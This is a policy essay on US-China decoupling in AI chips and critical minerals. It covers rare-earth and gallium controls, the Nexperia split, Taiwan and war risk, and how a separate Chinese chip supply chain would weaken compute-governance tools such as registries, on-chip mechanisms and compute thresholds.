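China has hubs of its own, since it refines over 90% of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics. In August 2023, ten months after the first countrywide American chip controls, it began to require export licences for gallium and for germanium, which is used in fibre-optic cables and infrared lenses. In December 2024, the day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, Beijing generally banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and some very hard materials. The same notice banned the sale of any dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American military.

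The rare-earth controls had a larger effect. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which keep the magnets in electric cars and missiles working at high temperatures. On 9 October it announced licences for five more. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, and said it would review case by case any sales for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below. Under these rules, a foreign chip factory or toolmaker could have needed China's permission to buy such goods from a third country, similar to how TSMC needs US permission to sell chips to a third country.

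The October controls came nine days after the Bureau of Industry and Security published its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each government suspended its new measure for a year. The status of the main measures at the start of December 2026 was:

| Measure | Introduced | Status |
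|---|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use sales to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
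| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The two governments matched their dates deliberately. On 9 November 2026, three days after a video call between officials, both renewed their suspensions for two months (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). The Bureau of Industry and Security published the American renewal as *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The Chinese ministry announced its extension in a short statement with no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

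A week later Washington published its rule on renting chips abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), but Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen on 19 November. On 24 November the ministry also extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban by two months. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension may show goodwill, but because it is so short, it also maintains the threat of a renewed ban while the two governments negotiate.

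### What the minerals changed in Washington

China's leverage has worked at least twice, with the United States giving up a restriction on technology each time to keep buying a raw material. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was part of a deal over magnets. Washington also suspended the Affiliates Rule after it had been in force for only six weeks.

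In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo expects Chinese licensing to constrain American action for at least a decade and dismisses some officials' hope that the United States could greatly reduce its dependence within a year. Triolo criticizes the chip controls and advises companies on China at a consultancy, but American officials also seem to take the problem seriously. They have started Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals, and Pax Silica, a partnership with allies on AI supply chains.

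The rental rule is evidence against the stronger form of Triolo's claim. Washington published it three days before the Shenzhen summit, with the rare-earth truce due to expire in January. The rule restricted far more computing power than the H20 and H200 sales had provided in 2026. China's mineral supplies have evidently made new American controls riskier to impose, but they have not enabled Beijing to block them.

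Beijing also has a reason not to carry out its threats. A cut-off would speed up the search for substitutes, as the 2010 quota cuts did, and leave China with less leverage next time. Keeping its controls suspended preserves more of that leverage, although the threat alone has prompted the American stockpile.

A country that expects to lose leverage soon has an incentive to use it while it lasts. American officials who think China will have its own advanced chips by the 2030s may want to restrict chip exports to China now, and Chinese officials who see other countries building refineries may want to restrict rare earth exports for the same reason. The years in which both countries are becoming less dependent could therefore be tenser than the years before or after.

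### Nexperia

The European and Chinese operations of the chipmaker Nexperia have already separated. Nexperia is a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech. It makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, which cars contain by the hundred. It made most of its wafers in Europe and sent many of them to Dongguan in southern China for packaging. About 70% of its shipments came from the Dongguan plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

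Washington had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would have covered Nexperia too. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia because it feared Wingtech would move production and know-how to China. A Dutch court then suspended Wingtech's founder as Nexperia's chief executive. Beijing responded by blocking exports from the Dongguan plant, and within weeks carmakers in several countries warned that they might have to stop production.

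China later allowed exports again and the Dutch government suspended its order, but the company remained split. The European side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese side looked for wafers elsewhere. By September 2026, the Chinese side had told Yicai that it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of setting up a competing supply chain in China (Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

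Nexperia recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). Those losses equal more than half of its 2025 revenue of $2.04 billion. Court-appointed officials are now looking for investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed splitting off the Chinese operations, but they deny planning to do so (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

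Each side began with something the other needed and lost much of that leverage once its former partner found a substitute. The Chinese side found one in about a year, but it was replacing wafers for simple chips, which many factories can make. A Chinese company that loses access to TSMC's 3-nanometre process has no such alternative. The dispute also shows that even a simple step can be a chokepoint, since packaging cheap transistors is among the easiest steps in the industry.

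### Losing sight of the other side

A supplier learns a lot about its customers. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold to Alibaba, and a toolmaker's engineers can see which machines a factory is running and how often they break down. Trade in chips therefore gives the United States what Farrell and Newman call a panopticon effect, though it is less complete than in banking because companies hold the information and don't routinely pass it to the government.

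In October 2022, American suppliers pulled hundreds of engineers out of the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Triolo argues that this drastically reduced what leading companies know about chipmaking in China.

It is hard to say how much worse American estimates have become as a result. The Commerce Department's forecast of China's 2025 AI chip production was about a quarter of later estimates for Huawei alone, though it may have left out chips that Huawei made with TSMC's dies. But outsiders still estimate SMIC's capacity from teardowns, import records and guesses about yield, and a wider range of plausible answers makes it easier for both hawks and doves to believe what suits them.

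China loses less information than the United States does. American companies publish detailed accounts, and the press worldwide reports Nvidia's sales and the hyperscalers' building plans. China's export licences may even give it a new source of information, because officials who review rare earth sales case by case learn who the foreign customers are and what they make.

Poor information matters for security because governments may fight, or provoke each other, when they disagree about who would win. Officials who underestimate China's chip production may expect a new restriction to do more damage than it can. If they overestimate it, they may think they have little time left to act.

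### Taiwan's foundries and the risk of war

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips on an island that Beijing claims as its territory. The journalist Craig Addison argued in *Silicon Shield* (2001) that Taiwan's chip industry helps protect it. A war would probably stop the factories, which would hurt China's own economy, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan.

If dependence on Taiwanese chips deters Beijing from attacking Taiwan, then a China able to make its own chips would lose less from a war and might be more willing to start one. Export controls that push China to build its own supply chain might therefore increase the risk of war.

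The controls may already have weakened the deterrent, because China cannot lawfully get advanced AI chips from TSMC and so would not lose them in a war. China still benefits from TSMC's other work. In 2025, for example, TSMC made a processor for the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi on one of its 3-nanometre nodes, although the November 2026 rule makes such orders harder to place.

The United States now has much more AI computing power at stake in Taiwan than China does. If TSMC's Taiwanese factories stopped, Nvidia would lose most of its output, while Huawei, which now gets its logic dies from SMIC, would keep most of its own. A Chinese government that cared mainly about its position relative to the United States could see this as a reason to blockade Taiwan. The same dependence gives Washington a stronger reason to prevent a blockade. That reason will gradually weaken as TSMC invests more in Arizona,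 where its planned investment totaled $165 billion as of March 2025.

Many people who study Taiwan argue that chips matter little in Beijing's decisions about the island. Beijing's claim dates from 1949, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. The two sides came close to war in 1954 and 1958, when Taiwan had no significant chip industry, and again in 1995 and 1996, when it had one. Chinese leaders present unification as a matter of sovereignty and their own legitimacy, and any decision to invade would depend heavily on whether they thought their army could succeed and whether the United States would fight.

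A war would also do enormous economic damage in other ways. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would reduce China's GDP by 16.7% in the first year, compared with 6.7% for the United States and about 10% for the world. Those figures include the effects of sanctions, lost trade and disrupted shipping as well as the loss of chips. A complete domestic chip industry would spare China only part of that damage, so it seems unlikely that chips alone would determine whether China goes to war.

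This reply is convincing about a deliberate decision to take Taiwan for its own sake, but less so about the possibility that denying China chips creates a new motive for war. Triolo notes that some American officials defend the controls by saying that the first country to build superintelligent AI would gain a decisive military advantage. If Chinese leaders came to believe this too, and thought they were losing because they could not get chips, they would have a reason to stop the factories that supply their rival, whatever they thought about unification. No public evidence shows that they reason this way, and Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s suggests that it did not feel desperate for computing power in 2026.

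### Expected trade matters more than present trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile these arguments in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014). He argues that leaders care less about how much they trade today than about how much they expect to trade in future. Dependence encourages peace when leaders expect trade to continue, but when they expect to be cut off, it makes them feel exposed, and force may look like a way to secure what they need.

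A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Say a country gains 100 from trade if it continues and loses 60 if its partner cuts it off, because it has to rebuild industries that relied on imports. A less dependent country gains only 30 from trade but loses only 10 from a cut-off. The value each can expect from staying at peace is:

(chance that trade continues × gain) − (chance of a cut-off × loss)

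| | 90% chance that trade continues | 30% chance that trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily dependent country | 84 | −12 |
| Less dependent country | 26 | 2 |

Under Copeland's theory, a country that depends heavily on trade has the most to lose from a war if it expects that trade to continue. If it expects to lose the trade, it also expects to end up worse off than if it had never traded, which gives it the strongest reason to do something drastic. Whether decoupling raises the risk of war therefore depends on what China would otherwise expect. If China could count on buying foreign chips for decades, building its own would weaken an incentive for peace. After several years of changing American rules, it probably can't count on that, so the theory implies that a domestic supply chain might make it less likely to fight.

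Copeland's best-known case is Japan in 1941. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer. Japan had perhaps two years of fuel left, and its leaders went to war in December to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies while their navy could still sail.

Chip controls on China differ in two important ways from the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, which people who think the controls raise the risk of war often cite. AI chips keep working for years after a cut-off, so China does not face a date when its computers will stop. Japan could also pump oil from a captured field, whereas China could not run a captured TSMC factory without Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and the cooperation of TSMC's engineers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced machines remotely. China is therefore unlikely to attack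 Taiwan to obtain its chips, though it might still attack to deny them to others.

### What the evidence on trade and war shows

Political scientists have tested the link between trade and conflict by comparing thousands of pairs of countries. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that between 1950 and 1985, pairs that traded more relative to the size of their economies had fewer military disputes. But Katherine Barbieri, who studied the years from 1870 to 1938, found in 1996 that very close trading partners were more likely to clash. Britain and Germany, which traded heavily until they went to war in 1914, are the usual example.

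Conflict also reduces trade, which makes it hard to tell whether trade keeps the peace. If companies avoid countries that look likely to fight, peaceful pairs of countries will trade more even when trade does nothing to prevent conflict. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny tried to account for this in 2004 and found that the pacifying effect of trade disappeared. Other researchers have since found the effect again using different methods.

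*Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, is the study most relevant to decoupling. They studied conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and separated a country's trade with a possible enemy from its trade with the rest of the world. More trade with the enemy lowered the risk of conflict between the two, but more trade with the rest of the world raised it, because a country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. By these findings, the United States and China raise their risk of conflict both by buying less from each other and by buying more from third countries.

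These findings deserve limited weight here because most of the pairs of countries had no nuclear weapons, most of the disputes were far smaller than a war over Taiwan, and the researchers measured trade as a whole. Licensed AI chips are a tiny part of trade between the United States and China. If their importance is strategic rather than commercial, a statistical relationship based on the total value of trade will miss most of it. The studies provide some evidence that a broad economic separation would be dangerous, but very little about a separation limited to advanced chips.

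### Why less dependence can be a gain

Some analysts think lower dependence improves security, even though the two countries would then have less to lose from a rupture. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, argued in the 1970s that close interdependence gives states more to quarrel about. A state that relies on a rival for something essential has to worry about losing it and may try to control the source.

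American mineral policy follows this reasoning. If the United States had been able to get magnets elsewhere, Beijing could not have used them to reopen sales of the H20, and Washington could have set its chip controls according to what it thought they achieved. Other suppliers would also make missile production more secure. Triolo expects Beijing never to license rare-earth magnets for the American military. The Chinese government can make the same argument about relying on Nvidia, and in effect did so when it kept most of the H200s out of the mainland.

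When a country makes itself less vulnerable, it gains freedom of action and its rival loses leverage over it. If the United States found other sources of rare earths while China still needed foreign chips, Washington would have less reason to hold back from further export controls. If China replaced its foreign chips first, it could threaten to cut off rare earths with less fear of losing computing power in return.

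The two governments could both be safer if they reduced their vulnerabilities at a similar pace and continued the trade that neither considers a threat. Crises like the one in October 2025 would then do less damage, and hundreds of billions of dollars of ordinary business would still give each a reason to avoid a war. On present estimates, however, the United States will probably end its dependence on Chinese minerals before China ends its dependence on foreign chipmaking technology, so Beijing's leverage may be at its strongest now. New refineries take years to build but use existing technology, while China may need until the late 2030s to produce EUV machines in commercial quantities.

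## Which ways of governing AI through compute would a separate supply chain weaken?

Some forms of compute governance are becoming less effective even while China still depends on foreign chipmaking machines. The US government can block Nvidia from selling a chip to Tencent or set conditions on the sale, but it can do neither when Tencent buys an Ascend chip that SMIC made with an old Dutch machine. Other forms work through the government of the country where a developer or data centre operates, so they apply equally to both chips.

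| Tool | Who has to cooperate | Washington's reach over Chinese-made chips |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | Makers of the chip or of something it needs | Only through machines, parts and memory |
| Conditions of sale | A seller whose buyers have no good alternative | None |
| A registry at the foundry | Every foundry that can make AI chips | None unless Beijing takes part |
| On-chip mechanisms | The chip's designer and manufacturer | None unless Beijing requires them |
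| Duties on cloud providers | Providers under the government's authority | The same as for American chips |
| Rules triggered by training compute | Developers under the government's authority | The same, but compliance is harder to check |

### Denying chips

Congress may soon pass the AI Overwatch Act, a bill in the defence package that would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The ban would apply to Nvidia and its American competitors, but Chinese companies could still buy from Huawei.

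To limit Huawei's own chips, Washington has to withhold the memory, lithography machines and spare parts used to make them. That reduces how many chips China makes, but Washington cannot choose who gets them. With export licences, BIS can approve sales to Tencent and refuse sales to a military laboratory. If SMIC makes the chips, Beijing can have the laboratory's order filled first and leave Tencent short. Each time a Chinese supplier replaces a foreign one, Washington also has one fewer input to withhold.

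Washington also claims legal authority over some finished Chinese chips. In 2025 the Trump administration warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C anywhere could violate American export rules (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). The warning could deter a foreign phone company that also buys American equipment, but it would deter a Chinese company that Washington has already cut off much less.

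### Conditions of sale

A government can attach conditions to a sale, such as monthly reports or visits by inspectors, instead of refusing it. A buyer will accept a condition if it costs less than going without the chip. Matching one Nvidia B300 with Huawei's chips costs about $95,000 more than buying the B300, so a buyer who could get either would accept conditions costing almost that much per B300. For work limited by memory bandwidth, where the two companies' chips already offer similar value, the buyer would have little financial reason to accept any condition.

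This assumes that Huawei can deliver. While buyers have to wait for Chinese chips, a company that needs computing power now would still accept considerable inconvenience to get Nvidia's. That will change as Huawei's output grows, even for buyers who never choose Huawei. A Malaysian cloud company, for example, could use a quote from Huawei to resist Washington's terms and then buy from Nvidia anyway. A separate supply chain therefore weakens conditions of sale even for American chips, which is unusual among the ways of governing AI through compute.

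In principle, the United States and its allies could also offer SMIC the foreign parts and repairs that its lithography machines need, in exchange for inspections or a count of the AI chips it makes. Beijing would have good reason to refuse, though, and the offer will lose its value once Chinese lithography machines are reliable.

### Counting chips at the foundry

Sastry and colleagues consider an international chip registry to which foundries and later owners would have to report every AI chip. Inspectors could then compare the registry with the chips they find in a data centre.

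If TSMC, Samsung and Intel took part and Chinese foundries did not, the register would still cover more than 95% of the AI computing power produced in 2026. That would be enough to trace smuggled Nvidia chips, because all of them would be registered. But it would not be enough to show that nobody has a secret cluster, because Chinese foundries would add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year outside the register. An unregistered AI chip would be evidence of a violation if every foundry reported, but without the Chinese foundries it may be a Huawei Ascend chip that was never required to be registered.

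Outside estimates of Chinese production give only a rough national total. An inspector can't use them to work out how many chips a particular company should have, which is what a registry is mainly for.

### Mechanisms inside the chip

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 technical ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI hardware. Some use information that data centres already collect. Others would have to be built into the chip, so they depend entirely on the companies that design and make it.

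The Chip Security Act could bring the first of these, a signal that reveals where a chip is, into wide use. The signal works by timing. A trusted computer sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that the manufacturer put there. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time between question and answer puts an upper limit on the distance:

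answer after 2 milliseconds: 200 × 2 ÷ 2 = at most 200 km away

A computer in Singapore could confirm in this way that a chip is in southern Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal would take at least 26 milliseconds to go there and back by fibre, or about 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. To pass the test, the smuggler would have to extract the secret key and use it on a machine in Malaysia. A slow answer proves little by itself, because network congestion also causes delays.

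In the House committee's version, which Rehman quotes, the Act's location requirement applies to covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would help Washington deny Nvidia chips to China for as long as Chinese companies want them enough to smuggle them, but it would do nothing about Ascend chips, because Huawei controls their keys and firmware.

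More ambitious proposals would limit how much work a chip can do. One design spreads up to 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip performs calculations. When the allowance runs out, the circuits block essential parts of the chip until the owner gets a new licence. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. A second design puts one supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it checks all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. This design is easier to protect physically, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

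The cheapest option is to adapt the counters that H100s already have for measuring their own performance. Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, because software can access them. All three designs need the chip designer's cooperation. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, wide deployment would come between late 2031 and 2034.

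Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers could put such mechanisms into nearly every AI chip is ending. For Chinese-made chips, it has arguably ended already. SMIC can use foreign lithography machines to make chips without an American meter, because the designer decides what goes into the circuit. For the other 95% of new computing power, the period could last much longer, although buyers who dislike the meter will increasingly have other suppliers to choose from.

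Sastry and colleagues also discuss limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that owners could not combine them for a large training run. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, so it would lose more from such a limit than Nvidia would.

### Duties on cloud providers

A cloud company knows a lot about its customers, regardless of who made its chips. For billing, it already records how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between the chips. Governments could require it to check customers' identities and report its largest customers. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power use and network traffic. One system that Ansari describes was right 95% of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

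These duties rest on a government's authority over companies in its territory. The American order of 2023, since revoked, applied reporting rules to clusters with fast networks that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. An equally powerful cluster of Huawei chips in Texas would have counted too. Alibaba's data centres in China were outside American law before decoupling began, so Washington loses no authority over them when Alibaba replaces its Nvidia chips.

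The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad relies on American export law covering the chips, although it resembles a duty on cloud providers. It gives Washington influence over a Malaysian data centre that contains such chips. If the operator bought Huawei chips instead, it could rent them to ByteDance without the licence this rule requires, though the American warning about Huawei's 910C might still worry it. Governments that want their rules about cloud customers to keep working after decoupling would therefore do better to base them on where the provider operates than on where its chips came from.

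The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so it would depend on companies being willing to report paying customers. A customer that one company turns away or reports can also divide its work among several others, and no single provider would see all of it.

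### Rules triggered by training compute

Some laws apply to a model once its developer has used a certain amount of compute to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips, and the usual rule of thumb puts its training compute almost exactly at that threshold. If Meituan offers the model in the EU, it has the same duties as an American developer whose model took as much compute to train.

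But European authorities would find it harder to check what Meituan told them. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical way to verify the figures. Records of chip sales can provide a rough check, because the number of chips a company owns limits how many operations it can have performed. Nvidia's records could help with an American or European developer, but only Huawei or the Chinese government could supply such records for Ascend chips.

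Compute thresholds also have problems that would exist even with a single supply chain. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds did not cover the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. Ball would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models instead of setting a threshold for individual models. That approach depends even less on who makes the chips, but it requires a government to have authority over the company.

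### How many Chinese chips would a large training run need?

A separate supply chain can be far too small to compete with Nvidia and still large enough to defeat some controls. The estimate below is original, apart from Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's output. It asks how many chips a developer would need to perform 10²⁶ operations, the notification threshold in the revoked American order, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

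one H100: 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ operations

whole run: 10²⁶ ÷ (3.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 H100-equivalents

share of Huawei's 2026 output: 29,000 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 3%

The run would need about 38,000 Ascend 910Cs, fewer than the 50,000 Chinese chips Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. Huawei's output for the year would be enough for 30 such runs at once.

The 40% is optimistic for Chinese chips. Meituan's training run seems to have achieved only about 8% of a 910C's peak speed. The number of chips rises in proportion as utilisation falls:

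| Share of peak speed | H100-equivalents needed | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29,000 | 3% |
| 20% | 59,000 | 7% |
| 8% | 146,000 | 17% |

A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. At 8% of peak speed, 50,000 910Cs would finish the run in a little over a year. Experiments and failed attempts also need computing power. If they took four times as much as the final run, the total including that run would be about 17% of Huawei's output at 40% of peak speed and 83% at 8%.

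Cutting off foreign memory would make a large training run harder but not impossible. Huawei's 2026 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a quarter of them would be enough for the run. At 8%, the run would take all of them about four months, leaving none for Huawei's other customers.

Better algorithms reduce the requirement further every year. Ball puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. Reading that cautiously as a factor of four, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter as many in a year and a sixteenth in two:

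| Year | Operations needed | H100-equivalents at 40% | H100-equivalents at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 146,000 |
| After one year | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 7,300 | 37,000 |
| After two years | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 | 9,100 |

At that rate, better algorithms would make up for Meituan's low utilisation in about 14 months. The true rate is uncertain, and a Chinese developer may not know every method that American companies use. But even if the compute required only halved each year, a fixed number of Chinese chips would support increasingly capable models. A control aimed at a fixed level of ability would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters to keep working, whoever made the chips.

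Outsiders would still have a fair chance of noticing the run itself. At the power draw of H100s, 29,000 chips need about 37 megawatts before cooling, and less efficient Chinese chips would probably need more. They would use more than 240 times as much electricity per day as training the BLOOM language model did in 2022. Satellites can also detect the heat. But many data centres are that size, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would wrongly flag other work, such as a climate simulation, as AI training.

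Of the four properties that make compute governable, a separate supply chain would mainly remove the concentration of supply, and with it Washington's power to keep chips from a buyer. Large data centres would still be detectable, and chips would still be countable.

### Keeping ahead and keeping everyone below a limit

Whether 29,000 chips matter depends on what the control is meant to achieve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, and two of them illustrate this. In one, the United States races to develop the most powerful systems and tries to stay ahead of other countries. In the other, governments halt dangerous AI development everywhere until researchers know how to do it safely. Barnett and Scher favour the halt, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers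 human extinction the likely result of building superhuman AI soon.

To stay ahead, the United States only needs to limit China's computing power relative to its own. Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's, and a Chinese training run of 10²⁶ operations hardly changes that lead. OpenAI could have done as many operations in less than two days using all the computing power it had at the end of 2025, at 40% utilisation. American controls can therefore keep China behind even while Chinese chip factories keep increasing their output.

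A 26-fold advantage in computing power is worth less in time than it sounds. If algorithms become four times as efficient each year, a developer with one twenty-sixth of the computing power would reach the same level about 2.4 years later:

log(26) ÷ log(4) ≈ 2.4 years

If efficiency doubles each year, the delay would be 4.7 years. This estimate assumes that both countries use the same share of their computing power for training and that their algorithms improve at the same speed, so it is only a rough guide. Leading American developers may use their extra chips to find better algorithms sooner, which would lengthen the delay.

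A halt requires an absolute limit on compute, so the size of America's lead does not matter. If governments agreed that no one should train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a few per cent of one year's production at Huawei would give a developer enough chips to exceed that limit. The governments that controlled a single supply chain could have refused to sell large numbers of chips to anyone who did not cooperate, but with two supply chains, this works only if both American and Chinese suppliers refuse.

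Barnett and Scher also consider a world in which countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. They think it could be stable only if each country can see the others' projects and damage them if necessary. Those conditions depend on training runs being large and conspicuous, so Chinese-made chips would do little to undermine them. They consider the arrangement risky for other reasons, mainly because sabotage could escalate into war.

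Current American policy mostly needs a relative limit, since BIS describes its aims in terms of what China can buy and make. A decline in Washington's ability to enforce an absolute limit may therefore go unnoticed. If the government judged its controls by how far behind Chinese models were, it could reasonably call them a success even as Chinese factories began making enough chips that nobody outside China could prevent a given training run.

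### Buyers outside China

Each of the controls on chips also has less reach in other countries if Huawei can sell its chips there. In June 2026 Huawei was considering deploying its chips in Latin America (Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). It was also competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, and the Trump administration was preparing a rival bid (Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*).

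Huawei's best prospect was Malaysia, where the government was seriously considering Ascend 910C chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project. Stan reported in September that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before. At that point Malaysia had not signed anything or announced a supplier, and the number of chips was unclear (Wang 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). On 9 December Techkoll reported that Malaysia was building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese.

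Huawei could supply a project of that size. If Malaysia spent the whole budget on 910Cs at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for the newer 950DT, it would get:

$494 million ÷ $20,000 ≈ 25,000 chips

25,000 × 0.76 ≈ 19,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Huawei's 2026 output

The real number would be lower because Malaysia also has to pay for buildings, networks and electricity. Supplying the region's commercial data centres would be much harder, because the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies alone to rent more capacity abroad by the end of 2026 than Huawei makes in a year. Every chip Huawei exports also leaves one fewer for the Chinese customers waiting for them. For the next few years, Huawei can probably win a few government projects for the sake of prestige or diplomacy, but it can't replace Nvidia across South-east Asia.

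That may change as Huawei's products and output improve. Its Ascend 960 chip is due to go on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's growth will depend on the supply of Chinese memory, and that Chinese developers will want most of the extra chips.

Critics argue that strict American conditions create customers for Huawei, and events after the November 2026 rule give the argument some support. Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to stop sending its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Buyers in these countries now have to plan for Nvidia orders that may never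 arrive, as Chinese companies had to after 2022.

Malaysia's interest in Huawei became public more than two months before the rule, which suggests that other motives matter too. The project is meant to give the country more control over its national data, and the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said that Malaysia does not want only to consume foreign technology. A government with these aims might want a second supplier even if Washington imposed no conditions.

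The November rule suits such governments particularly badly. Malaysia could still easily rent computing power from an American cloud company, which the rule exempts from the licence requirement, but a country that wants its own AI system is trying to avoid that dependence. If Washington wants to stop governments from turning to Huawei, it might do better to offer quick licences for modest national projects and keep the strictest conditions for large commercial data centres, where Huawei has too few chips to compete.

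The Egyptian contest shows another way a rival supplier weakens conditions. When Washington is competing with Huawei for a contract, it has a reason to ask for less monitoring in return for American chips. BIS says it wants to promote American technology worldwide and prevent its misuse. It could pursue both aims fairly easily when buyers had no alternative, but each condition it adds may now make an American company lose a sale.

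### Beijing's control over its own chain

A separate Chinese supply chain would also be concentrated, mainly in Huawei, SMIC and CXMT. The Chinese government could order SMIC to record every AI chip it makes, require Huawei to add a meter or a location check, and decide which companies get the chips. It would not need anything like the foreign direct product rule, because all three companies are in China. It might well find compute easier to govern than the US government does, because so much of the American supply depends on a factory in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands.

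On this view, decoupling gives a second government the power to govern AI through chips and leaves the first with less of that power. This is a fair objection to the claim that a separate supply chain weakens compute governance in general. Beijing has already shown that it can license rare earth exports case by case and decide how many H200 AI chips its companies receive.

Beijing might not use this power to limit AI. In 2026 it used its influence mainly to make companies buy more Chinese chips and to help manufacturers expand. It also denounced American plans to add new chip controls, including location checks, to the defence bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If the Chinese government became worried about losing control of advanced AI, it could change course quickly, perhaps more quickly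 than Congress, but other countries would have trouble confirming the change.

Competition for foreign customers could also weaken both governments' rules. If Washington demanded a usage meter in every exported chip, Huawei could advertise chips without one, much as Thales Alenia once sold satellites free of American controls, and Nvidia could do the same if Beijing demanded a meter. Either government could more easily require a mechanism at home, where its companies have to obey, than in countries where the other's companies are competing for sales. In the case of Malaysia's two systems, Washington could set conditions for the American chips and Beijing for the Chinese ones, but only the Malaysian government would have authority over both.

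## Could two separate supply chains be governed by agreement?

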